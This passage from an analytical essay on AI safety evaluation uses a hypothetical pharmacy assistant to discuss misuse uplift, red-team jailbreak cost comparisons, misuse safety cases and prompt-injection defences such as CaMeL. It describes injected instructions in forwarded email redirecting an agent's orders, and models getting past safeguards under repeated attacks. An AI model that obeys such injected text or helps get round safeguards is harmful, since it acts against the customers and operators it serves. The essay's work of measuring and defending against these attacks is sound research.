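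The experiment was also narrower than the formula in other respects. Its scaffolds were only system prompts, with no retrieval, tools or memory. The context stayed roughly the same and no real users took part, so the experiment provides evidence about $S$ but not about $C$.

A much larger experiment, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), had more mixed results. It scored 60,112 responses from six models on tests of bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals. The models answered directly or through one of three scaffolds. One let the model reason in steps and use simple tools, and another added a second copy of the model as a critic. With these two, the combined share of safe responses fell by only 0.8 percentage points from 75.9%. The third split each question into smaller tasks, and the share fell to 68.6%. It usually left the multiple-choice options out of the smaller tasks, so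 part of that fall may come from how the test works rather than worse behaviour.

The averages don't show how widely the models differed. On the same sycophancy questions, the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test.

### When a model test is enough

Neither experiment shows that model tests are useless. The formula implies only that $M$ doesn't determine $B$ by itself. If a team fixes the scaffold at $S_0$ and the context at $C_0$, then

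$$g(M) = f(M, S_0, C_0)$$

depends only on the model, and the team can compare models fairly. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend something similar, with standard scaffolds for benchmarks and a report of the conditions under which each result holds. The pharmacy can go further and use its own scaffold and its customers' questions.

A model test can also give an upper bound on the product's error rate if the design allows it. For example, if the pharmacy's filter can only pass on an answer or block it, the assistant can't give dangerous answers more often than the model does on the same inputs. Vishwarupe and colleagues go further and claim that evidence from a lower level always gives an upper bound for the levels above. Their own results contradict this, since Claude scored 0.42 as a plain chatbot and 2.00 with the right scaffold. GPT-4o also behaved better in ChatGPT than through the API.

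The developer probably needs to repeat her tests after any change to the scaffold that could affect doses. Gringras treated differences of up to 2 percentage points as negligible, which is reasonable for comparing benchmark scores. But 2 percentage points is 2,000 answers in 100,000, and the pharmacy's limit is 1 in 100,000.

Fixing the context is harder because it includes what people type. OpenAI now does this with Deployment Simulation. It takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's reply from each, and has a candidate model write a new one. OpenAI then looks for bad behaviour in the new replies, estimates how common it will be, and checks the estimate after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports results for GPT-5.4. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency in real use changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the method predicted the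 direction of the change 92% of the time. Direction is easier to predict than the rate, but this is still good evidence that tests before release can work when the inputs are realistic.

The method would probably have revealed the flattery of April 2025 if somebody had looked for it in the replies. It is less suited to problems that develop slowly, because the earlier part of each conversation contains users' reactions to the old model. Outside researchers can't easily use it because the conversations are private. OpenAI has looked into whether public conversations could be used instead.

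A new product has no conversations to replay. The pharmacy could start with questions customers have emailed to its staff, although people probably write differently to a chatbot. Once a small group of customers has tried the assistant, the developer can replace the emails with their conversations and run the tests again.

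## Misuse resistance: from a limit on harm to tests of a model and its safeguards

The pharmacy's developer needs to know how often someone who wants to poison a person would get material help from the assistant, and how much difference that help would make. She can't learn much about this by replaying ordinary conversations, because very few customers have that aim, and those who do will word their questions to get an answer.

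She also has to decide what to test. If misuse resistance is a property of the model, she can compare providers' red-team results and rent the model that did best. If it belongs only to the finished product, those results may be of little use to her. Researchers have argued about which is true since 2024.

### Can a model be safe by itself?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question about a model without knowing how it is used. Their main example is a phishing email, which might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment. Only the attachment is malicious, and the model that writes the email never sees it. The only way to make the model refuse to write phishing emails is therefore to make it refuse to write emails at all. They also argue that most of a bioterrorist's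 questions would concern ordinary bioengineering. They conclude that defences against misuse should mostly sit outside the model, as email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses do.

The pharmacy has the same problem, because a worried parent and a poisoner can ask in exactly the same words how many tablets of a painkiller are dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor's exceptions are kinds of content that are a problem whatever anybody does with them, such as sexual abuse images of children. In a footnote, they also consider it worthwhile for developers to refuse all requests for intimate images of adults. The argument from missing context applies to these requests too, because a model can't tell whether the person in the picture consented. So where a defence belongs also depends on how much harm a blanket refusal prevents and how many legitimate users it turns away. Refusing to write any emails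 would turn away far too many, but refusing a narrow set of questions about pathogens could be acceptable because few people have a good reason to ask them.

O'Keefe replied in May 2024 with a post titled *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. O'Keefe means that the best place to intervene is sometimes the model and sometimes the system or its surroundings, and that a general rule against either is unhelpful. This is good advice, but it doesn't quite contradict Narayanan and Kapoor. Improving a model can make a system safer even if nobody can judge the model's safety on its own, just as better brakes make a car safer.

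A test of the model comes closest to settling the question of misuse when the model isn't capable of helping with it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use). An inability safety case rests on the model's limited capabilities, while a control safety case rests on measures against misuse. Inability is probably the closest a model can come to being safe by itself, but it still depends partly on the scaffold, since a model that lacks some dangerous knowledge may be able to use it when a search tool supplies it.

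The service around a model can also provide some of the missing context. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes giving answers that could serve good or bad ends only to verified users. The pharmacy could let hospital pharmacists sign in and ask about overdoses in more detail than the public can. Narayanan and Kapoor add that an account with hundreds of requests is easier to judge than a single request. A test of the model alone would not cover either measure.

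### Upstream and downstream

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, trace the disagreement to two traditions. In upstream safety, companies that develop general-purpose models assess what a model can do, largely without reference to a particular application. Downstream safety is traditional safety engineering, which starts from a hazard in a particular setting, as Pai did for the aircraft brake.

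The three University of York researchers have doubts about analysing a component without its context. One of them advised on an electric car motor that a manufacturer could fit to each wheel, to the rear axle, or in several other arrangements. Analysing every possible arrangement was harder than analysing one actual design.

The objection is weaker for a general-purpose chatbot, even though a language model has far more possible uses than a motor, because there may be no downstream engineer to do the analysis. The user decides what the chatbot is for, and its provider is the last organisation that can put safeguards between the user and the model. The provider therefore has to think about misuse in general. The pharmacy has an easier task because its assistant has one purpose and can decline everything else.

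The most useful idea McDermid and colleagues bring from traditional engineering is common-mode failure, in which several parts fail in the same way at the same time. Suppose a model answers 10% of the harmful requests it should refuse, and a filter misses 10% of harmful answers. If the failures are independent, 1% of the requests succeed. If the filter is an adapted copy of the same model, it may miss the same answers that the model failed to recognise as harmful, and close to 10% of the requests could succeed. Separate tests of the model and the filter can't distinguish these cases, so the team has to test the two together.

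McDermid and colleagues also point out that safety engineers often aim for failure rates of one in a million or less, while attackers have got past models' safeguards in tens of percent of tests. They add that whether such a rate is acceptable depends on the context of use. To judge that, a developer has to estimate how much harm would result at that rate.

### Four factors and their tests

For one kind of harm, the connection can be a product of four factors:

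$$\Delta H = N \times q \times \Delta p \times D$$

$\Delta H$ is the expected harm per year that the AI system adds. $N$ is the number of attempts per year by people who try to use it for this harm, and $q$ is the share of them who get material help despite the safeguards. $\Delta p$ is the uplift, which is how much the help increases a person's chance of success. $D$ is the harm done by one success.

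| Factor | Evidence for it | What the evidence is about |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts, $N$ | past crimes, monitoring of accounts, expert estimates | people outside the product |
| Share who get help, $q$ | red-team exercise with every safeguard switched on | the model and its safeguards together |
| Uplift, $\Delta p$ | trial of people with and without the assistant, safeguards off; benchmarks as an early indication | mainly the model and its tools |
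| Severity, $D$ | analysis by experts on the threat | the harm itself |

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) want uplift to become a core measure of AI safety. They define it as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow, and they recommend measuring it in studies with people. This definition makes a lot of testing unnecessary for the pharmacy, because anyone can read the official leaflets and an assistant that repeats them gives a poisoner almost no uplift. The developer should test mainly for harmful help that the leaflets don't contain.

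The formula also gives a pass mark for the safeguards. Suppose a developer accepts at most 0.01 additional successes per year, or one in a century, and expects 50 attempts per year:

| Uplift for a person who gets help | Largest acceptable share who get help |
|---|---|
| 4 percentage points | 1 in 200 |
| 0.4 percentage points | 1 in 20 |
| 0.02 percentage points | everyone |

In the last row, the developer can make an inability argument and needs no safeguards. The other rows require a control argument, and the model's measured capability determines how good the safeguards must be. The developer is allocating a single limit on harm between the model and its safeguards.

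The calculation can go wrong if the developer uses averages. Suppose 90 of 100 attempts are half-hearted. Only 1% of these get help, which raises their chance of success by 1 percentage point. The other 10 are determined, and half of them get help that raises their chance by 20 points. On average, 5.9% of attempts get help and the uplift is 2.9 points, which gives 0.17 additional successes. The correct figure is about 1, roughly six times as many, because the attempts most likely to get past the safeguards also benefit most from the help.

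It is also a mistake to take $q$ from the share of attack texts that succeed, because one person can try many times. If 1 in 1,000 independent tries succeeds, a person who makes 2,000 tries has an 86% chance of getting through at least once. A filter that lets through a tenth as many tries lowers this to 18%. Closing the account after 20 tries lowers it to 2% even with the old filter, if the person can't open another account.

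The number of attempts is harder to estimate. Goldstein and Sastry's *The PPOu Framework* offers a structured way to assess how likely malicious use is and describes existing approaches as fragmented. A developer can at least calculate how the result changes if her estimate of $N$ is wrong by a factor of ten.

### A misuse safety case

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works out this kind of argument for a hypothetical company. The company's assistant would be dangerous without safeguards, so the company can't argue that it lacks dangerous capabilities. The company has to show that, with the safeguards in place, the assistant adds no more than an amount $T$ to the expected harm.

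The argument has three main claims. First, the assistant can add this much risk only by helping novices along one route to large-scale harm. Second, if the company keeps the safeguards and follows its policies, the risk from that route stays below $T$. Third, the safeguards will stay in place and remain effective.

A novice is someone with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The safeguards include trained refusals, filters on requests and replies, identity checks and account bans.

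To test the safeguards, experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represent the whole route. A red team then tries to get the assistant to answer them. The team's members should be more skilled than the novices, be paid for succeeding, and own no shares in the company. The company grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected assistant), and records how many requests each member gets answered and how long that takes. It can test account bans separately and add the delay they cause.

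The result is an amount of time instead of a success rate. Clymer and colleagues convert time into risk with the formula

$$R = aD \int_0^\infty p(t)\, f_T(t)\, dt$$

where $a$ is the number of attempts per year, $D$ the expected damage per success, and $p(t)$ the chance that a person who spends time $t$ succeeds. $f_T(t)$ is the distribution of the time people are willing to spend. The company calculates $R$ with the protected assistant and without any assistant, and the difference is the harm the assistant adds.

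Safeguards lower the risk by using up the novice's time:

$$p_{\text{post}}\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

Here $p_{\text{pre}}$ is the chance of success with the unprotected assistant and $p_{\text{post}}$ is the chance with the protected one. The novice makes $r$ requests at a rate of $Q$ per day and needs extra time $E(r)$ to get past the safeguards. For example, 60 requests at 2 per day take 30 days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 30 days, the novice has made only as much progress after 60 days as a user without safeguards makes in 30.

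With invented figures, and safeguards that double the time needed, the calculation looks like this:

| Days a person will spend | Share of attempts | Success without the assistant | Success with it, unprotected | Success with it, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60% | 0% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 60 | 30% | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 120 | 10% | 3% | 10% | 5% |
| Average | | 0.6% | 3.7% | 1.4% |

With ten attempts per year, the unprotected assistant adds 0.31 successes per year and the protected one adds 0.08. If the limit is 0.05, the company has to improve the safeguards before release. In its website summary of the work, the AI Security Institute, a British government body that employs some of the researchers, describes this link from red-team results to an estimate of risk as the main contribution.

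The formula has a flaw that matters most for well-protected assistants. If the safeguards made everything take four times as long, somebody willing to spend 120 days would have a 2% chance of success, the same as an unhindered user after 30 days, but lower than the 3% chance without any assistant. The formula therefore implies that the assistant makes the world safer, because it assumes that novices keep struggling with the safeguards when they could go to a library. This can be fixed easily by using the higher of the two chances for each amount of time.

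### One month to respond

A safeguard that works at release may fail later, when many more people are looking for weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the company continue red teaming as long as the assistant is available. If the estimated risk is on track to reach the limit, the company has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

They check whether a month is enough time to react by simulating all the safeguards suddenly failing. With their example figures, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit, because most novices are still at an early stage of a long project. They acknowledge that the choice of a month is arbitrary. The approach also depends on the harm taking a long time to prepare, and they say it is hard to justify for threats that need only a few requests. In the pharmacy example, a poisoner might need only one answer, so the pharmacy can't count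 on having a month to react. It has to rely on low uplift and on safeguards that work the first time.

Several of the assumptions are questionable even for slow threats. The simulation assumes that a new way around the safeguards doesn't change the number of attempts, although news of it could attract people who wouldn't otherwise have tried. It also assumes that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt requires, so the assistant can't make a successful attack more damaging. And the first claim covers only novices, but somebody with half the necessary skills may gain more from an assistant than a beginner who can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

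Much of the evidence is also weaker than the formulas suggest. The only evidence that the requests are representative, and that the uplift model's assumptions and parameters are conservative, is "expert assessment". Clymer and colleagues describe the uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but still think it is better than no model. That seems right, mainly because the safety case shows which estimates its conclusion depends on, whereas a developer who only reports that a red team found few problems leaves those estimates out.

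### 153 novices in a laboratory

The largest published laboratory experiment on uplift suggests that expert assessments can be far off. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that simulate the production of a virus. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content, so the trial provides evidence about $\Delta p$ rather than $q$.

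The main measure was the share of participants who completed the three core tasks:

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by specialists and experienced forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

In the same period, leading models outperformed experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and of planning and troubleshooting laboratory work. Hong and colleagues had chosen the models for their scores on such benchmarks. Anyone who treated those scores as a direct measure of uplift would have expected a large effect.

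So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it doesn't show that the models had no effect. A rough calculation from the nine successes gives a range for the true difference in success rate from 9 percentage points worse with the models to 6 points better. In the example with 50 attempts per year, an uplift of 6 points would mean that the developer could let at most 1 in 300 people get help, while an uplift of zero would make safeguards unnecessary. The developer can't tell from the main result which case applies.

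Other results point to a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of participants with the models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. Participants with the models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success in a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A developer still has to convert this ratio into a difference in percentage points, because multiplying by 1.4 adds 20 points to a 50% chance but only 0.4 points to a 1% chance.

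Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between the benchmark and laboratory results. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Participants may also not have used the models as well as they could have; 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded a picture. But those who used the models more didn't do better in the cell culture task, which counts somewhat against the idea that more practice would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because it is easier to learn manual skills by watching somebody.

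The figures apply to models that are now well over a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using them as a worst case. A trial like this takes months to run and publish, so it will always describe models that developers have already replaced. Benchmarks are quick enough to run on every new model, but a single trial can't show how much uplift a given benchmark score implies. Repeating the laboratory trial from time to time and comparing the results with benchmark scores would help developers learn this.

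### Four models under the same attacks

The best public comparison for $q$ comes from FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation. FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each. FAR.AI defines a universal jailbreak as a technique that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or hacking.

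| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | none found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found; probably more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all fields tested, $24 for hacking alone |

Before this, companies had mostly compared their safeguards with those of their own earlier models, so customers could learn little about how one company's model compared with another's. The pharmacy's developer can now see a difference of more than a hundredfold between models she might rent. She should still check that the safeguards FAR.AI tested apply to the service she would use, since a provider can run different filters in different products.

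The dollar figures estimate what an attacker with little expertise would spend on the search using FAR.AI's own tools, which isn't the same as $q$. FAR.AI says that a skilled attacker could probably find many more weaknesses. The two best results are lower limits, and FAR.AI warns that they don't certify the models as secure. Clymer and colleagues consider novices with up to $30,000, so some could afford an attack even on a model that costs $14,000 to defeat. To estimate $q$, the developer would also need to know how many people would pay that much, and how many would lose their accounts before they succeeded.

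A comparison like this also creates a problem for the definition of uplift, because people who fail with one model will probably try another. Suppose two companies offer equally helpful models and neither has effective safeguards. Withdrawing one model would change nothing, so each company can truthfully say that its own model adds no risk, even though withdrawing both would remove the added risk. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend judging a model by its marginal risk compared with existing models and other technology. That is reasonable for deciding whether one more release makes things worse, but as a limit for each company it would allow everyone's safeguards to be as weak as the weakest on the market. Vaccaro and colleagues' comparison with conventional tools avoids this problem, provided that other companies' chatbots don't count as conventional.

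Red-team results also go out of date when a company acts on them. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI reports that GPT-5's safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse were stronger than those of earlier OpenAI models, but that its testers still got past all the real-time safeguards. OpenAI was able to fix that weakness before release. A result from before the fix would have overstated $q$ for the released product, and only another test could measure the difference.

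### Removing hacking material from the training data

Developers who publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, can't ban users or force them to keep a filter. Their main option is to make the model itself less capable of harm. The Chinese company Moonshot did this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) describes the announcement as unusually frank about how the company had measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws.

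*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot took material about cyberattacks out of the training data, which lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, so the removal undid about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. It probably reduced the uplift somewhat, but the new model is still much better at hacking than the old one.

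Kimi K3, the older model, is a useful comparison because British and American government institutes had tested it. The Decoder reports that they found it far behind the leading US models at offensive hacking, and that its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with such work. The argument for tolerating weak safeguards was that the model's capability was limited, and that argument is much weaker at 81% than at 33%.

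Moonshot's case supports O'Keefe's position better than any argument about emails, because when the weights are public, nearly all the misuse resistance a developer can provide has to come from the model. The case also shows the limits of that approach, since general programming skill is useful for hacking, and users can give a model the missing material themselves or train it further. Trained refusals still make a difference, as long as users can't remove them. In a separate study of fraud, UK AISI found that text-based models gave only limited practical help, but that openly available "uncensored" models gave noticeably more than models with safety training.

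The result also doesn't directly show a reduction in harm. A score of 81% on a hacking test measures capability, and Hong and colleagues' trial showed that capability and uplift can be only loosely connected in biology. The connection may well be closer in hacking, where the model can do more of the work itself and the work takes no manual skill.

### Capability thresholds

Large AI companies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which their own policies call for stronger safeguards. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level, and the designation required stronger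 safeguards.

Here a model evaluation matters because its result determines how much protection the rest of the system must provide. Using a threshold is a coarse version of the calculation with $\Delta p$ and $q$. In the formula, the acceptable share of attackers who get help falls gradually as uplift rises, whereas with a threshold, a model just below the line needs much less protection than one just above it, even if an attacker would hardly notice the difference. A threshold is easier to apply, though, because nobody has to estimate the number of attackers.

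OpenAI's new monitoring safeguard requires about 20% more computing, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The same article reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the policy that contains the thresholds, after Astra had come close to the critical threshold.

OpenAI also requires different protection at different stages. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it keeps models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when its own staff use them, and adds protection against misuse at scale when it releases them to the public. An evaluation can therefore matter before a product exists.

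Anthropic has also tied its safeguards to its models' capabilities. Clymer and colleagues recount that in 2025 it saw a substantial probability that its next model would need stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, and that it later activated them for a new release. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes four companies that said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities and that they had responded with safeguards. The companies had moved from arguing that their models couldn't help someone cause biological harm to arguing that their safeguards would prevent it, which makes tests of the safeguards much more important.

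Anthropic acknowledges that trained refusals and filters leave dangerous knowledge in the model. Ideally, it would restrict that knowledge to trusted users without affecting the model's other abilities. If this worked, a developer could test whether a capability is absent and rely less on every filter working. Moonshot's experience suggests that restricting knowledge this precisely is difficult through training data selection alone.

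McDermid and colleagues discuss Google DeepMind's version, which calls the thresholds critical capability levels. They object that a capability is not a hazard. They compare it to an aircraft engine burst that cuts power, fuel and hydraulic lines at once, where engineers still have to trace the many possible consequences. They are also uneasy about a safeguard level that aims to keep incidents below a set number, since any number above zero seems too high for the worst harms. They suggest counting an incident whenever a safeguard has to step in. With several layers of protection, a team would then see problems building up while the remaining layers still worked. For the pharmacy, this could mean using its own logs to count how often the filter stops a harmful answer that the model should have refused.

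OpenAI now wants structured safety documentation before it continues any large reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls that an aspiration and acknowledges how hard it is to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Clymer and colleagues leave open both the value of $T$ and the unit of harm, and expect the company to start from the risk levels in its own safety policy. Unlike in aviation, the company that wants to release the assistant would therefore also decide how much harm is acceptable.

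## Prompt injection: moving a security requirement from the model to the architecture

Someone can misuse the pharmacy's assistant without being a customer. If the assistant reads emails or web pages, an attacker can put instructions in one of them and wait for the assistant to treat them as a request. Security researchers call this prompt injection, or more exactly, indirect prompt injection. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from direct prompt injection, where users type the instructions themselves.

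Prompt injection works because a language model reads everything in one context. According to teaching slides from UT Austin, the user's request and the attacker's text reach the model as the same kind of tokens. The slides cite EchoLeak, a real case in which one email made Microsoft Copilot leak files. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the tricks con artists use on people, so they are hard to recognise by their wording.

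Suppose the pharmacy lets its assistant place repeat orders and read emails that customers forward. A customer forwards what looks like a message from her clinic and asks for the medicine it mentions. The message also contains an instruction for the assistant to deliver the order to another address. The pharmacy requires that no text the assistant reads may cause an action the customer hasn't authorised.

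ISO/IEC 25010 puts this requirement under security, probably as integrity or resistance, however the team builds the assistant. But the property depends on the architecture, and the team can assign the requirement to the model or to the software around it. Each choice calls for different model evaluations.

### Asking the model to resist

If the model has to meet the requirement, its provider trains it to prioritise instructions from users and developers over text it finds elsewhere. The scaffold can help by marking untrusted text, repeating the user's request after it, or filtering out suspicious passages. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that such defences generally rely on learned behaviour and give no hard guarantee.

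The evaluation that matters is then the attack success rate, the share of injected instructions that the model carries out. AgentDojo is a widely used benchmark for it, in which an agent uses simulated tools for office work, banking, travel booking and team messaging. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced 97 harmless tasks and 629 security test cases, each combining a task with an attacker's goal. Later versions have over 900 cases. As *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains, the benchmark places the attacker's text where untrusted text naturally appears, such as the body of an email. It then checks whether the simulated environment has changed, for example whether money has moved, so it doesn't need a language model to judge the result.

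If the assistant receives 2,000 hostile emails a year and the pharmacy tolerates one wrong order in ten years, at most 1 attack in 20,000 may succeed. The developer would need to test about 60,000 independent attacks, with none succeeding, to show this with 95% confidence by the formula that Patel and Jung used for car detectors.

The best models have improved quickly but still fall short of that. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, resisted 99.79% of automated indirect attacks, up from 96.23%. OpenAI also dropped two older injection tests because recent models had saturated them. A failure rate of 0.21% would still mean about four wrong orders a year at the pharmacy, about forty times its limit. Real attackers may be less skilled than OpenAI's automated one, so the true figure could be lower, but the pharmacy can't count on that.

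The success rate also depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. If attempts were independent, at least one of a hundred would succeed about 99% of the time. The lower observed rate suggests that the model resists almost every attack in some situations and gives way easily in others.

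The success rate of an attack also depends on the product. According to VentureBeat, an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a system where the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. A developer building an assistant that clicks through web pages would therefore learn very little about its security from the coding result.

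Comparing providers is harder still. In another article, VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 covered injection only in connections to other services, using attacks OpenAI already knew. Anthropic published results for attempts and for whole scenarios, with and without safeguards, so a figure of 99% from one company and 1% from the other may not measure the same thing.

OpenAI has said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). Later tests of Claude Opus 5 don't disprove this. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on browser agents running the model failed in all 129 test scenarios. But even if those scenarios were a random sample of real ones, up to 2.3% of real scenarios could still be vulnerable, at 95% confidence. In Gray Swan's more general test, 2.0% of attacks on the model succeeded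 within 15 attempts.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

The other allocation assumes that a model which reads hostile text may obey it, and limits what can happen next. In 2023, Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models, one that can act and one that reads untrusted text. Debenedetti and colleagues developed the idea into CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a Google DeepMind design, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. At the pharmacy, the steps would be as follows:

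1. **Plan.** A language model, the planner, reads the customer's request and a description of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: open the forwarded email, find the name of the medicine, check the stock, and order the medicine to the address on the customer's account.
2. **Run.** An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the results as variables, and the planner never sees what they contain.
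3. **Read.** When the program needs something from the email, the interpreter gives the text to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, here the name of a medicine.
4. **Tag.** The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. It also keeps track of which values depend on which others.
5. **Check.** Before each tool call, a policy looks at the tool, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call. The policies are short Python functions that people write in advance.

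The line about a different delivery address now has no effect on the delivery. The planner has already specified that the address comes from the account, and the quarantined model can't place orders even if it follows the line.

It can still return the wrong medicine, so the design needs the policies as well as the separation. In Nikolaou and colleagues' sample plan, an agent looks for Bob's email address in a message channel and sends him the time of a meeting. An attacker who can write in the channel can't add a step to this plan but might get the agent to use another address. A rule that recipients must not come from untrusted text prevents this, but it also stops the agent when nobody is attacking, because Bob's real address comes from the same channel.

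### AgentDojo with and without CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* tested CaMeL on AgentDojo. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises the outcome as nearly all attacks eliminated, with comparable task performance. Peters-Gill and colleagues provide newer figures. They rearranged AgentDojo so that one agent passes work to several specialised ones, and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. They left all the policies out, so the results show the effect of separating plan and data by itself:

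| Model | Harmless tasks completed without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL in every agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0% | 0% |

On average, the attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. CaMeL helped most where the model was most vulnerable, and with CaMeL in place, the agents' choice of model made little difference.

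Flash Lite's low attack success rate without CaMeL is probably misleading. A model that completes only 28% of its users' tasks will often fail at the attacker's task too, so some of its apparent resistance may just reflect low capability. A developer who looked only at attack success would prefer Flash Lite to GPT-4.1 by a wide margin.

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL could only worsen its results on this benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this doesn't show general immunity, because the benchmark's attacks may be too weak. In a large red-teaming competition they cite, attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model. Still, for the strongest models, the case for CaMeL now depends more on its guarantee than on its AgentDojo results.

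CaMeL's guarantee comes with a drop in task completion, which averaged 21.6 percentage points on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks without attacks. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drop was 13.4 points. Most failures occurred because the planner has to commit to a plan before it sees any data. An ordinary agent can fetch a second document if it opens an email and finds that it needs one, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if the planner anticipated the need.

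Enforcing policies further reduces the number of tasks completed. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. Their counts imply that CaMeL completed 49 tasks, failed 22 because the plan didn't do what the user wanted, and blocked the other 26. A better planner might complete many of the 22. Most of the 26 would probably need different policies, or a person to approve the action.

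### Different evaluations for the same requirement

The pharmacy's requirement is the same under both allocations, but the developer would look at different columns of her benchmark table:

| Test | If the model must resist | If the architecture separates plan and data |
|---|---|---|
| How often the model obeys injected instructions | decides whether the product is acceptable | says little about the planner, which never reads them; still of some use for the quarantined model |
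| How well it completes tasks when it can react to each result | needed | a poor guide |
| How well it writes a complete plan before seeing any data | not needed | decides whether the product is useful |
| How accurately it extracts a value from misleading text | useful | needed, because a wrong value may satisfy every policy |
| Whether it can repair a plan that breaks a rule | not needed | useful if the design allows a second try |
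| Tests of the interpreter, the policies and the tags | not applicable | needed, mostly as ordinary software tests |

If the model itself must resist prompt injection, the developer would rule out GPT-4.1, because 36.1% of attacks on it succeed. With CaMeL, the attack success rates of GPT-4.1 and Flash Lite differ by half a percentage point, so she would choose between them mainly by how many tasks each completes under the restrictions. She may need two shortlists, because the planner and the quarantined model can be different models.

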